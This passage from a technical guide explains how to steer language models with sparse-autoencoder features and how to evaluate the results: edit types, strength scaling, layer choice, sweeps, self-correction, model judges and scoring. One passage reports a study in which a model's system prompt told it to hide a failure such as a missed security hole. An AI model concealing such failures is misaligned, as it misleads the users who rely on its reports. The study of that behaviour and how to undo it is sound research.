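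With a target of 10, clamping adds 8 times the direction at a token where $z$ is 2. Where $z$ is 12, it subtracts 2 times the direction, which weakens a feature the user was trying to strengthen. Adding 10 times the direction pushes the feature upward in both cases. The two edits are identical where $z$ is 0, which for a narrow feature is nearly every token. Neuronpedia lists an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on 0.007% of tokens, or about one in 14,000. For that feature, the choice between adding and clamping matters mainly once the model has started writing about the tower.

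The choice between clamping and adding matters more when you want to suppress a feature. Clamping it to zero removes it from the tokens where it is active and leaves other tokens unchanged. Adding a negative multiple of $d$ shifts the activations at every token, including those where the feature was inactive, and nobody knows in advance what effect moving in the opposite direction to, say, an Eiffel Tower feature will have.

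Early code for Goodfire's API offered both edits, called "nudge" (adding, the default) and "pin" (clamping). Customers could also pin a feature to true or false, which the code converted to 0.5 and −0.3. "False" set a negative activation, which an encoder with a ReLU never produces. Goodfire's reference page for the same function lists only a feature and a value, not the type of edit, so anyone repeating an Ember experiment needs to find out which edit the software made.

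Neuronpedia offers three methods, and they treat the same strength very differently. They work with the projection $p = x \cdot d$, which measures how far the vector already extends along the direction when $d$ has length 1. This is related to $z$ but not equal to it, because the encoder has its own weights and offsets. According to Neuronpedia's guide, Simple Additive adds the strength times the direction, Orthogonal Decomp multiplies the part of the vector along the direction by the strength, and Projection Cap stops the vector from going past the strength along the direction. With the strength set to 2, the projection changes as follows:

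| Projection before | Simple Additive | Orthogonal Decomp | Projection Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Only Simple Additive, the default, can introduce a concept where the projection is zero. Orthogonal Decomp multiplies the existing projection, so it has no effect there, and a setting of 1 leaves any projection unchanged.

### Why a strength means nothing by itself

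Suppose you add 8 times a direction of length 1. If the vector has a length of 20, the change is 40% of its length. If the vector has a length of 200, the change is only 4%. A more informative number is the ratio

$$r = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert d\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean length. The length of $d$ is in the formula because not every SAE scales its decoder directions to 1.

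Adding a multiple of $d$ to $x$ changes both the direction and the length of the vector. If $d$ is at right angles to $x$, adding a length of 8 along $d$ turns the vector of length 20 by 22 degrees and stretches it to 21.5. The same addition turns the vector of length 200 by about 2 degrees and barely changes its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separated the two effects in seven language models and found that models represent concepts mainly through direction, but that length still affects how stable the steered model is. The paper therefore recommends setting the direction and length changes separately instead of controlling both with one strength.

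This also helps explain why strong steering produces nonsense. Llama's layers rescale the vector to a standard length before using it, so a large addition shrinks everything else in it. Adding a steering vector of length 60 to the vector of length 20 would leave the original contents, including the user's question, at about a third of their normal size.

Strengths don't carry over between tools. Goodfire told Ember customers that values typically lay between −1 and 1. Its code sent each feature's maximum activation with the edit, which suggests that the server scaled the value by that maximum. Neuronpedia's example for Gemma 2 2B uses a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4. Aleph Alpha's steering tool builds its directions from the customer's own examples, and the company's guide *Enable user-defined steering for a checkpoint* suggests starting at 0.062 for the chat version of Llama 3.1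 8B. The Eiffel Tower project described below ended up at 8.5 on the same model. Anyone who reports a strength should also report the edit, the layer, and the lengths of $d$ and $x$.

### Which layer, which tokens and how many features

The vector usually gets longer as it passes through the model, because every layer adds to it. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B using the opening lines of *Moby-Dick*. The average length was roughly equal to the layer number (about 15 at layer 15). A strength of 8 would be more than twice the vector's length at layer 3 but less than a third of its length at layer 27, so moving an edit to another layer means setting its strength again.

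Steering is normally applied at the layer the SAE was trained on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) instead took directions from Goodfire's layer-50 SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and added them at layer 33, because the results were better there. This can work because all the layers share one residual stream, so a direction may keep some of its meaning across layers. They acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing results could introduce bias. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered the same 80-layer model with directions that didn't come from an SAE, and steering worked best around layers 26 to 29. Layer 50 may therefore be rather late for steering this model, though neither study set out to find the best layer for SAE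 features.

The software can change all tokens, including those in the user's prompt, or only the ones the model generates. Louapre's code changes every token. Goodfire usually started at the first token of the reply. Neuronpedia has a separate switch for special tokens. These settings are worth reporting in any write-up because changing the prompt's tokens alters how the model represents the question, while changing only the reply's tokens does not.

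If you steer with several features at the same layer, their directions add up, and the size of the total depends on how much they overlap. Two features at strength 8.5 add up to a change of about 12 if their directions are at right angles, and about 17 if they are near-duplicates. SAEs often contain near-duplicates, so features that are each at a safe strength can be too strong together. Comparing the length of the whole sum with the length of $x$ shows whether this has happened.

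### Steering only when a condition holds

Constant steering affects every reply, including the ones that were already fine. Ember's conditional edits could avoid this. In one of Goodfire's examples, the software sets a pirate feature to 0.4 whenever a whale feature rises above 0.75, so the model should talk like a pirate only when the subject is whales. Conditions could compare two features or combine several with "and" and "or". A condition could also stop the reply or run the customer's own code. The AutoConditional tool generated the condition from a description such as "when the model talks about whales and penguins".

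The threshold also needs testing. Another Goodfire page uses a threshold of 0.3 for the same whale condition. A low threshold would turn on the pirate steering after a passing mention of the sea, and a high one might miss a question about orcas. AutoConditional chose both the features and the threshold, which saved the customer some work, but both choices still needed checking.

Herbster and colleagues apply the condition to each token separately. They wanted to restore honesty in a model whose system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before a conversation) told it to conceal a failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review. They generated honest and dishonest replies to 50 scenarios and trained a probe (a logistic regression) to tell the two groups apart. This gave them a direction $d$, scaled to length 1, and a threshold $m$ on the projection $p$. They then compared constant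 adding with two gated methods. One moves a token to a target value $s$:

$$x' = x + (s - p)\,d \quad \text{if } p < m$$

The other reflects it across the threshold, with $\alpha = 1$ giving an exact mirror image:

$$x' = x + 2\alpha\,(m - p)\,d \quad \text{if } p < m$$

The target method and the mirror both leave the token unchanged if $p$ is at or above $m$. Suppose the threshold $m$ is 4, the target is 10 and constant adding contributes 5. A token with $p = 1$ goes to 6 with constant adding, 10 with the target method and 7 with the mirror. A token at 3.5, just below the threshold, goes to 8.5, 10 and 4.5. A token at 8 is already above the threshold, so only constant adding changes it, to 13.

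All three methods restored much of the lost honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, with scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 from a model judge. They differed more in their side effects. Constant adding lowered scores on all three of the study's capability tests, even at the settings Herbster and colleagues chose as best, and it produced the most repetition in long conversations. Small changes in layer or strength also made it perform much worse, while the gated methods worked over a wider range. That tolerance may matter more than a slightly higher peak score to anyone who has to fix a setting in advance and then serve unknown prompts.

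The gate failed in one case, honesty steering on Llama. The vectors for ordinary, neutral text fell near or below the threshold, so the target method "corrected" text that had nothing to do with lying and lowered the model's capability. A gate needs to be tested on harmless text before anyone relies on it.

To get the same benefit with an SAE feature, the condition has to come from something other than the feature's own activation, as it does when the whale feature controls the pirate feature. The Eiffel Tower feature is inactive on nearly every token, so a rule such as "steer where the feature is weak" would steer almost everywhere.

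### Finding the usable range

A strength sweep runs the same prompts at a series of strengths and records how the behaviour and the text quality change. Louapre, of Hugging Face, published a detailed example. He wanted an open-source counterpart to Golden Gate Claude, based on the Eiffel Tower. He searched Neuronpedia for a matching feature in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found one clear match, at layer 15. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

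He needed a sweep because no single strength he tried by hand worked well on both prompts. When he asked "Who are you?", the model answered as if it were a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When he asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower.

The vectors at layer 15 have a length of about 15, so Louapre used 15 as a rough upper limit on the strength. The length of a layer's vectors is a sensible starting limit for any layer, because beyond it the added vector is longer than the original. He ran 50 prompts at each strength, with replies of up to 256 tokens. A model judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. He combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, as AxBench does.

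| Strength | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Almost the same as the unsteered model, with no mention of the tower |
| 5 to 10 | The tower appears, while fluency and instruction-following fall, with a sharp change around 7 to 9 |
| Above 10 | Mentions disappear again and the text breaks down into strings such as "E E E E" |

Louapre's best steering strength was 8.5, a little over half the length of the vector and 1.8 times the feature's highest recorded activation. He notes that Anthropic reported using five to ten times the maximum activation, or roughly 25 to 50 here, but his model almost always produced gibberish above 20. He couldn't explain the difference. A rule that sets the strength as a multiple of the maximum activation may therefore fail on another model.

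Next he tested 8.5 on 400 prompts with longer replies. The average ratings were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, but the average harmonic mean was only 0.44. With these ratings, a single reply can have a harmonic mean of 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the replies got a zero on at least one rating. Many replies either mentioned the tower but were incoherent or read well but left it out. The average for each rating doesn't show this, so it is better to check the share of replies that pass on every count. For comparison, a system prompt telling the unsteered model to mention the tower in every reply scored 1.67.

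The sweep was also noisy. By Louapre's formula, a difference between two settings with 400 replies each must be about 0.14 standard deviations to be significant. With 50 replies each, as in the sweep, it must be about 0.39. Fifty prompts are enough to show that a strength of 3 is too weak and 14 too strong, but not that 8.5 is better than 8 or 9.

You can detect some warning signs without a judge. Louapre measured the share of three-token sequences in each reply that were repeats, which had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction-following. In short replies, a share above 0.2 usually indicated a problem. You could use this measure to rule out the worst settings and run a judge only on the rest. It won't catch every failure. For example, Ramp Labs found that a Qwen model steered too hard towards "pizza" would insert half a sentence of Chinese into an English reply.

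Louapre then tried clamping at 8.5, which produced more mentions of the tower than adding 8.5 did, without harming the other ratings. AxBench, by contrast, had found clamping less effective on Gemma models. By the formula above, clamping never pushes harder than adding at the same strength, because $z$ is never negative, so a stronger push can't explain the gain. He suggests that clamping may prevent overshooting or counteract features that suppress the concept, but he didn't test either idea. Lowering the temperature (the randomness with which the model picks tokens) to 0.5 and penalising repeated tokens made the text more fluent. These two settings can also change an unsteered model's replies, so a fair comparison has to use them for both the steered and unsteered models.

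Using more features helped very little. Louapre found 19 features about the tower in seven layers and kept eight from the middle of the model. Trying ten strengths for each would have meant 100 million combinations, so he used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next combination. Every fifth step, he retested the best setting in case its result had been luck. Steering with two or eight features slightly improved fluency and instruction-following but slightly reduced mentions of the tower. The features may be redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination. About 20% of prompts still got a zero on at least one rating.

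A full sweep for each feature takes a lot of compute if you have many features to set. McKenzie and colleagues used a bisection search, which repeatedly narrows the range of possible strengths, to find the strength at which a judge's average score for staying on topic fell to 30 out of 100. That strength varied a lot from feature to feature. When they gave every feature the same strength, some produced gibberish and others had almost no effect. An automatic tool will have this problem if it uses one default strength for a whole SAE, which is a natural choice.

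### DeepSeek R1 and the opening of its reasoning

Sweeps and bisection both rely on assumptions about how a model responds, and Goodfire found that two of them did not hold for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company trained SAEs on R1 in 2025. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering from the first token of the reasoning, Goodfire's usual practice, failed. Steering worked only when it began after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

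More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in training that the model treats them as part of the prompt. One piece of evidence is the position of attention sinks, which are tokens with far higher average activation than the rest. Goodfire normally sees them at the start of a reply, but in R1 they appeared towards the end of the opening phrase. A feature that has no effect on a reasoning model at any strength may still work if the edit starts later, which is worth testing before rejecting the feature.

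R1 also behaved unexpectedly at high strengths. As the strength increases, most models become more and more fixated on the steered concept until the text breaks down. With some features, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only when Goodfire increased the strength further. In one example, Goodfire raised a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" to shorten the model's thinking about the meaning of life, and this worked at only some of the strengths from 0 to 10. A coarse sweep could miss the strengths that work. Bisection could also fail, because a normal-looking reply might mean that the strength is too low or too high.

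Goodfire guessed that training a model to reason makes it better at detecting when its internal state has become confused, so it stops and changes course. It described both effects as early observations and had not systematically studied how often either occurs.

### When a steered model corrects itself

McKenzie and colleagues studied a similar recovery in models not specially trained to reason. They asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each reply with a feature unrelated to the question. In one case, a feature for human body positions led Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, even though the steering was still on. The second attempt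 did include a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. In about half of those, the last attempt was better than the first, which gives a recovery rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. The 70B model also differed from the smaller ones in training and architecture, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

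Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so restarts under steering may not require the model to detect the interference inside itself. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model with steering turned off, and it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in the matching steered runs. The unsteered model also succeeded in about 95% of its corrections, compared with about 50% under steering.

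The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. Steered text scored 8.7 for staying on topic when it had no on-topic beginning, 30.4 when it followed a clean, on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it followed a natural correction. Having relevant text to continue from therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the correction's wording provides better context than an ordinary passage, or because processes inside the model resist the steering.

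The researchers also used Ember's contrastive search to find 26 features associated with self-correction. Clamping all 26 to zero cut the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while clamping random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery. About half of the 26 fired more on off-topic text and the rest fired less, so they don't form a simple off-topic detector.

For most products, a 3.8% recovery rate is a small problem, and it may be smaller still when steering towards a style. The study deliberately left out abstract features because models have trouble recognising that kind of steering as abnormal. A model steered to be funny, for example, is unlikely to stop and apologise for a joke. The system prompt can make the problem much larger. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4%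 to 31.7%. Instructions to stay on topic are common in commercial chatbots, so the strength sweep should use the product's actual system prompt and include a search of the replies for phrases such as "wait, that's not right".

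## Measuring the effect and designing the test

If you steer a chat model to be funny, you need to check whether its replies are funny, whether they are still coherent, and whether it still answers questions correctly. You need all three checks because an unsteered model can get full marks for coherence and accuracy without making a joke, and a badly oversteered one can just repeat the word "joke".

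It's best to measure humour, coherence and correctness on the same outputs. For example, you could have the steered model write out answers to exam questions and rate each answer on all three. You can then check whether the answers that became funny are also the ones that became wrong. A common shortcut is to measure behaviour on open-ended requests and accuracy on a separate multiple-choice exam, but if the exam results hold steady, the steering may just have had no effect on one-letter answers.

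Exam questions don't suit some behaviours. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, point out that there is no intuitive way to mention unicorns while solving a double integral, so they used 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite dad joke. Exam questions work for styles such as "funny" or "formal", but you will probably need both kinds of prompt for topics.

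### The wanted behaviour

The easiest way to measure behaviour is to count words. In *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda steered GPT-2 XL towards anger and counted a reply as a success if it contained a word from a list of anger-related words. The list included "idiot", but a reply that called the reader a fool and a child did not count, which they considered a likely false negative.

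Word lists also produce false positives. When Bhalla and colleagues steered a model towards religion, it generated the question "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?", which a keyword detector would count as a success.

Steering strength can also distort the count. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model and checks its predictions on eleven language models. In the simplified model, most words that belong to the target concept become more likely as the strength rises, up to a peak, and then less likely. Only the few words most strongly tied to the concept keep becoming more likely. If the word list omits those few, the count could fall even as the concept increasingly dominates the output.

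A trained classifier is a less crude measure. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, measured sentiment with a small model that estimates the probability that a text is positive. But ready-made classifiers exist only for common behaviours, and their training text rarely looks like the output of an oversteered model.

Model judges are the most flexible option because a rubric can describe almost any behaviour. But they can give a broken reply a high score for containing the right keywords. In one example, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept changes to itself. At a high strength the reply degenerated, and the judge gave it 0 out of 2 for fluency but +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to +5. The paper therefore filters out replies with low fluency before comparing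 behaviour scores.

Judges also make the opposite mistake. If a reply contains good jokes in bad grammar, a judge may lower its humour score because the whole reply seems poor. The bad grammar then lowers both the behaviour score and the coherence score.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) keep the ratings separate by asking the judge for each one in its own prompt. For the concept rating, they tell the judge to disregard grammar and logical coherence. When they tried one combined prompt, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. They also got much better ratings when the judge had to write a short explanation before scoring. The separation isn't perfect, because their rubric reserves the top concept score for "more natural integration", which depends partly on fluency.

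### Coherence

Studies use "coherence" to mean different things. Bhalla and colleagues include grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, while Wu and colleagues rate fluency and relation to the instruction separately. A well-written answer to the wrong question would lose points for coherence under the first scheme but get full marks for fluency under the second, so comparing their results requires reading the rubrics.

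Some measures of coherence don't need a judge. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. High perplexity often indicates garbled writing, but a reply that repeats one phrase is easy to predict, so it can have low perplexity. A rule-based grammar checker counts errors but doesn't check whether the reply is relevant to the prompt. Conmy and Nanda measured the steered model's prediction loss on ordinary text, which detects general damage to the model but can miss problems that appear only when it generates its own text.

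A judge can catch all of these failures in principle, but its scale may be hard to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and published some of its scores. A fluent reply about yoga retreats in Costa Rica got 7, a repetitive one about "a yoga class in a tree" got 6, and one that broke down into repeating the word "initially" got 5. A two-point drop can therefore separate usable text from garbage. Anyone who reports a small drop in coherence should include a few replies at the higher score and a few at the lower one.

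Reply length can also distort coherence scores. Experimenters usually stop the model after a fixed number of tokens, and a judge may mark a reply down for ending in mid-sentence. If steering makes replies longer, more of them will hit the limit and coherence will appear to fall. The fluency rubric in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) avoids this with an instruction not to penalise a reply for where it stops.

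### Questions with known answers

Accuracy seems the easiest of the three to measure. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test steered models on MMLU, MATH (mathematics problems), SuperGLUE (language-understanding tasks) and other benchmarks. The questions come with correct answers, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

Software still has to find the answer in the reply. A model steered to be funny may give the correct answer, B, in a joke that the software can't parse. Recording wrong and unusable answers separately is useful because a wrong answer suggests that the model has lost some ability, while an unusable one may only mean that its format changed.

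Some tests avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything. For example, Kaneko and colleagues use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and compare the probabilities the model gives to several ready-made answers. A model could do well on such a test even if it could no longer write coherently.

Average accuracy can also stay the same when steering changes many answers. If steering breaks 20 answers and fixes 20 others, 40 questions have a different result but the average doesn't move. Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering improved performance on tasks unrelated to the target. When they reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or turned into losses, so the improvement depended on the concept and was not a general benefit of small disturbances. Reversing the direction is an easy extra test when steering seems to have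 made a model smarter.

### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, you should have people rate some of the same replies. The sample should cover every steering strength and every score level, including broken replies, because a random sample may be mostly ordinary, fluent text, on which almost any judge does well. The raters should see the same text and rubric as the judge, without knowing which replies came from a steered model. Each reply needs at least two raters, because the agreement between people shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from the judge.

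The percentage of matching ratings can be misleading. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares a judge with a separate classifier on 45,200 replies to harmful requests, and the two agree 94.9% of the time. But the classifier marks only 11.5% of the replies as harmful, so a "judge" that always said "harmless" would agree with it 88.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

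Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both scorers assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. The judge marked 10.0% of the replies as compliance and the other scorer marked 11.5%, so $p_e = 0.10 \times 0.115 + 0.90 \times 0.885 \approx 0.81$, and kappa is about 0.74. For harmless requests, the judge agreed with a list of refusal phrases only 85.2% of the time, but kappa was still 0.70 because refusals were common, which lowered chance agreement. The same calculation works when one of the scorers is a person.

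*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports the check closest to this subject. Three people compared 200 steered outputs with their unsteered counterparts and decided whether the steered one showed the intended reasoning strategy more clearly. The judges agreed with these three people in 82% of cases, ranging from 75% for planning to 85% for understanding the problem. With 40 outputs per strategy, each strategy's figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the differences between strategies may be chance.

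Judges seem better at ranking methods than at rating single replies. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people rated 296 replies from five conditions, one of them unsteered, and their ratings ranked the conditions in the same order as the judge's. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares two judges. Their results for the main method were nearly identical (+15.25% and +15.42%), but they agreed on only 59.2% of 7,200 individual comparisons, with a kappa of 0.39. Averaging cancels out random disagreements but not a shared bias, so if both judges favor replies with keywords, the average scores will still reflect that.

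Fluency is harder to judge than topic. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human consensus on 99% of texts for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. The fluency scale had five levels, which makes an exact match less likely, and the texts came from diffusion language models, which don't generate text from left to right as Llama does. But the judge in the 296-reply study also differed from the human raters on fluency, scoring it more strictly than they did. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), people broadly agreed with GPT-4o but saw smaller differences between methods than it did.

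This evidence supports using a judge to decide which of two settings is better. It gives much less support to a claim such as "70% of steered replies are fluent enough to publish", which depends on the judge's threshold for fluency.

Many checks of automatic judges against human ratings are also small. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports moderately strong agreement between GPT-4o-mini and one annotator on 50 outputs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for a judge that sorted replies into normal, concept-related and corrupted, also measured against one person. With one annotator, you can't tell whether a second person would have agreed. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) is much larger, with more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people, and found that automatic scores tracked the ratings well. However,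 it covered basic emotions, which are probably easier to recognise than diplomacy or wit.

*MetaSteer* also warns that steering researchers often use one model both to generate outputs and to evaluate them. Using the same model to write the "funny" examples that guide feature selection and to judge the steered replies carries a similar risk. If that model recognises only a narrow range of humour, this would affect both the features selected and the scores, and the test could not detect it. A judge from another model family reduces this risk.

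### Combining the scores

A single score makes it easier to compare settings. The most common choice is the harmonic mean, which AxBench and Louapre both use. For a reply with a concept rating $c$, an instruction rating $i$ and a fluency rating $f$, each from 0 to 2, it is

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, $H$ is 0 by definition. Here are two outputs with the same arithmetic mean:

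| Output | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear concept, loosely related to the question, a bit clumsy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Clear concept, on topic, unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The harmonic mean for the first output is $3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$. No customer would want the second output, so the harmonic mean gives the more sensible result.

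Taking the arithmetic mean of a concept score and a coherence score can make failed steering look half successful. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) does this with two scores that each run from 0 to 100. An unsteered reply that is perfectly coherent but has no trace of the concept gets 50, and so does pure gibberish with a concept score of 100. To interpret a result of 55, readers need to know that an unsteered reply can score 50.

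The harmonic mean magnifies disagreements at the bottom of the scale. If concept and instruction are both rated 2, lowering fluency from 2 to 1 reduces the score from 2 to 1.5, but lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces the score from 1.5 to 0. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the judge rates a clumsy reply 0 or 1, and fluency is the rating on which judges and people seem to agree least. A stricter judge could make a method look much worse without any change in the text.

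It is also better to combine the ratings for each reply first and then average over replies, because averaging first hides the replies that got a zero. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower test, the harmonic mean of the three average ratings would have been 1.00, more than twice the 0.44 he got by combining the ratings reply by reply.

Even a correctly calculated combined score doesn't show how the steering failed. A reply gets 1.2 if any one of the ratings is 2 and the others are 1, so the same score could come from strong steering with clumsy text or weak steering with fluent text. An average of 1 could mean that every reply is mediocre or that half are perfect and half are useless. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a steered model could get full marks for explaining photosynthesis incorrectly in fluent pirate speech.

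### Plotting behaviour against coherence

A trade-off curve shows the behaviour and coherence scores separately. To draw one, you run a strength sweep and plot a point for each strength, with behaviour on the horizontal axis and coherence on the vertical axis. The curve usually starts at the unsteered model, in the upper left, and moves down and to the right as the strength rises. One method is clearly better than another if its curve is higher throughout, because it gives more coherent text for the same amount of behaviour. At very high strengths the curve can turn back to the left, as it would for the Eiffel Tower feature, because mentions of the tower disappeared when the text broke down. It helps to label each point with its strength.

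Conmy and Nanda used an early version of this plot, with the share of replies containing target words on one axis and the model's loss on the other. A single SAE feature for anger did better than an existing anger vector across the plot. For weddings, the vector they rebuilt from SAE features did slightly better than the original at small and large sizes but notably worse in between, so a test at only one size could have favored either vector.

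Bhalla and colleagues generalized the idea into two measures. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs in which the intended change appears. The coherence–intervention trade-off is how coherent the outputs remain at each success rate. They applied both measures to SAEs, probes, steering vectors and two "lens" methods, which edit the model's vector by raising the score of a chosen word in its vocabulary. They tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. An output counted as a success if it contained the topic's word or phrase.

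Strengths mean different things in different methods, so Bhalla and colleagues plotted success against the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector. The lens methods generally did best, reaching success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while coherence stayed within one point of the unsteered average. SAEs needed much larger changes to reach reasonable success rates, which the researchers attributed to unreliable labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" might respond to beans instead. All the methods gave a worse trade-off between success and coherence than prompting the model to talk about the topic.

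These results probably understate what SAE steering can do. The targets were single words and phrases, which suit a method that works directly on the vocabulary. The software also replaced the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which changed the model even before any steering. Goodfire avoids this by adding back the reconstruction error. The replies were also only 30 tokens long, which left little room for the topic to come up. The paper notes that even prompting would have succeeded more often in longer replies.

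Yang and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 with a suite of 15 measures. For methods with an adjustable strength, their main plot shows the average of eleven side effects against concept expression over a range of strengths. Averaging brings back part of the single-number problem, and the ranking of methods changed from one side effect to another. If accuracy in arithmetic matters most to your product, it would help to plot behaviour against arithmetic accuracy as well.

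### Four requirements for a realistic test

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that many reported successes came from demonstrations and convenient test formats. They set out four requirements for an evaluation:

1. It uses open-ended generation, as in the intended application.
2. It takes account of how confident the model is in the tokens it picks.
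3. It allows comparison between different behaviours.
4. It includes a comparison with the unsteered model.

They showed why the first requirement matters by steering Llama 2 7B Chat to be corrigible. When they asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone and offered two options, the steered model chose "Yes". When they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. With only the multiple-choice test, they would have counted the steering as a success, even though it didn't carry over to the kind of reply a chatbot user would see.

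The second requirement is to account for luck in sampling. The researchers steered the model to be short-sighted and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The model answered that it would wait, but at the point of decision it had given "latter" (wait) and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens. The steering had a large effect that the reply didn't show, and a different random seed could easily have produced the opposite reply.

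Pres and colleagues used pairs of ready-made continuations, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it, and measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. Good steering should raise the first and lower the second. They reported separate results for the cases where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the behaviour, because those are the cases where steering is needed. For truthfulness, Inference-Time Intervention raised the likelihood of the matching continuations and lowered that of the opposing ones, each by 0.08 on the study's normalised scale. The short-sightedness vector lowered the opposing continuations by 0.05 but also lowered the matching ones by 0.02, so it discouraged far-sighted answers without encouraging short-sighted ones.

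GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and the paper acknowledges that Llama 2 might never write such text itself. The likelihood of GPT-4's text also does not show whether the steered model's own replies are readable, so likelihoods work best alongside ratings of generated text. Wu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use model judges to score full replies to open-ended instructions. This meets the first requirement, but meeting the second would take repeated sampling.

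### Choosing the strength on separate prompts

As with choosing features, part of the best strength's lead is luck. If ten strengths each produce an acceptable reply half the time and you test each on its own set of 50 prompts, the best one will appear to succeed about 61% of the time on average. On new prompts, its success rate will fall back to around 50%.

The remedy is again to report the result on prompts that weren't used to make the choice. AxBench splits its instructions in half, makes the choice on one half and reports the result on the other. Kaneko and colleagues use three sets because they also have to find the features. For TruthfulQA, they find features on 491 questions, set the strength on 163 and test on another 163, and they fix every setting before looking at the test results.

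Some studies skip this step. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* gives each concept the highest score it reached at any strength. Yang and colleagues choose strengths on the full evaluation set and admit that this may make their results somewhat optimistic. However, they choose only one strength per method, based on the average score across all its concepts, which leaves less room for luck than choosing one for each concept.

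New prompts of the same kind are still an easy test. Yang and colleagues set steering strengths on English prompts, then tested them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. On Gemma 2 2B, for a steering vector made from the difference between two averages, the gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31, but the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58. Fluency losses grew for 9 of the 13 methods compared, and losses in relevance to the instruction grew for 11. If your users write in several languages, the final test set should include them all.

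### The unsteered model and random features

Every measure needs a baseline from the unsteered model, using the same prompts, system prompt and sampling settings. Only the difference from that baseline can count as an effect of steering, because the unsteered model already gives some funny replies and gets some exam questions wrong.

A test of software that routes the model's vector through an SAE may need a second control, with the SAE in place but the steering strength set to zero. Kaneko and colleagues measure the effect of steering against this control and report the change caused by the SAE separately. Comparing the steered model with the untouched model shows the change a customer would experience, and comparing it with the zero-strength control shows how much of that change comes from the chosen features.

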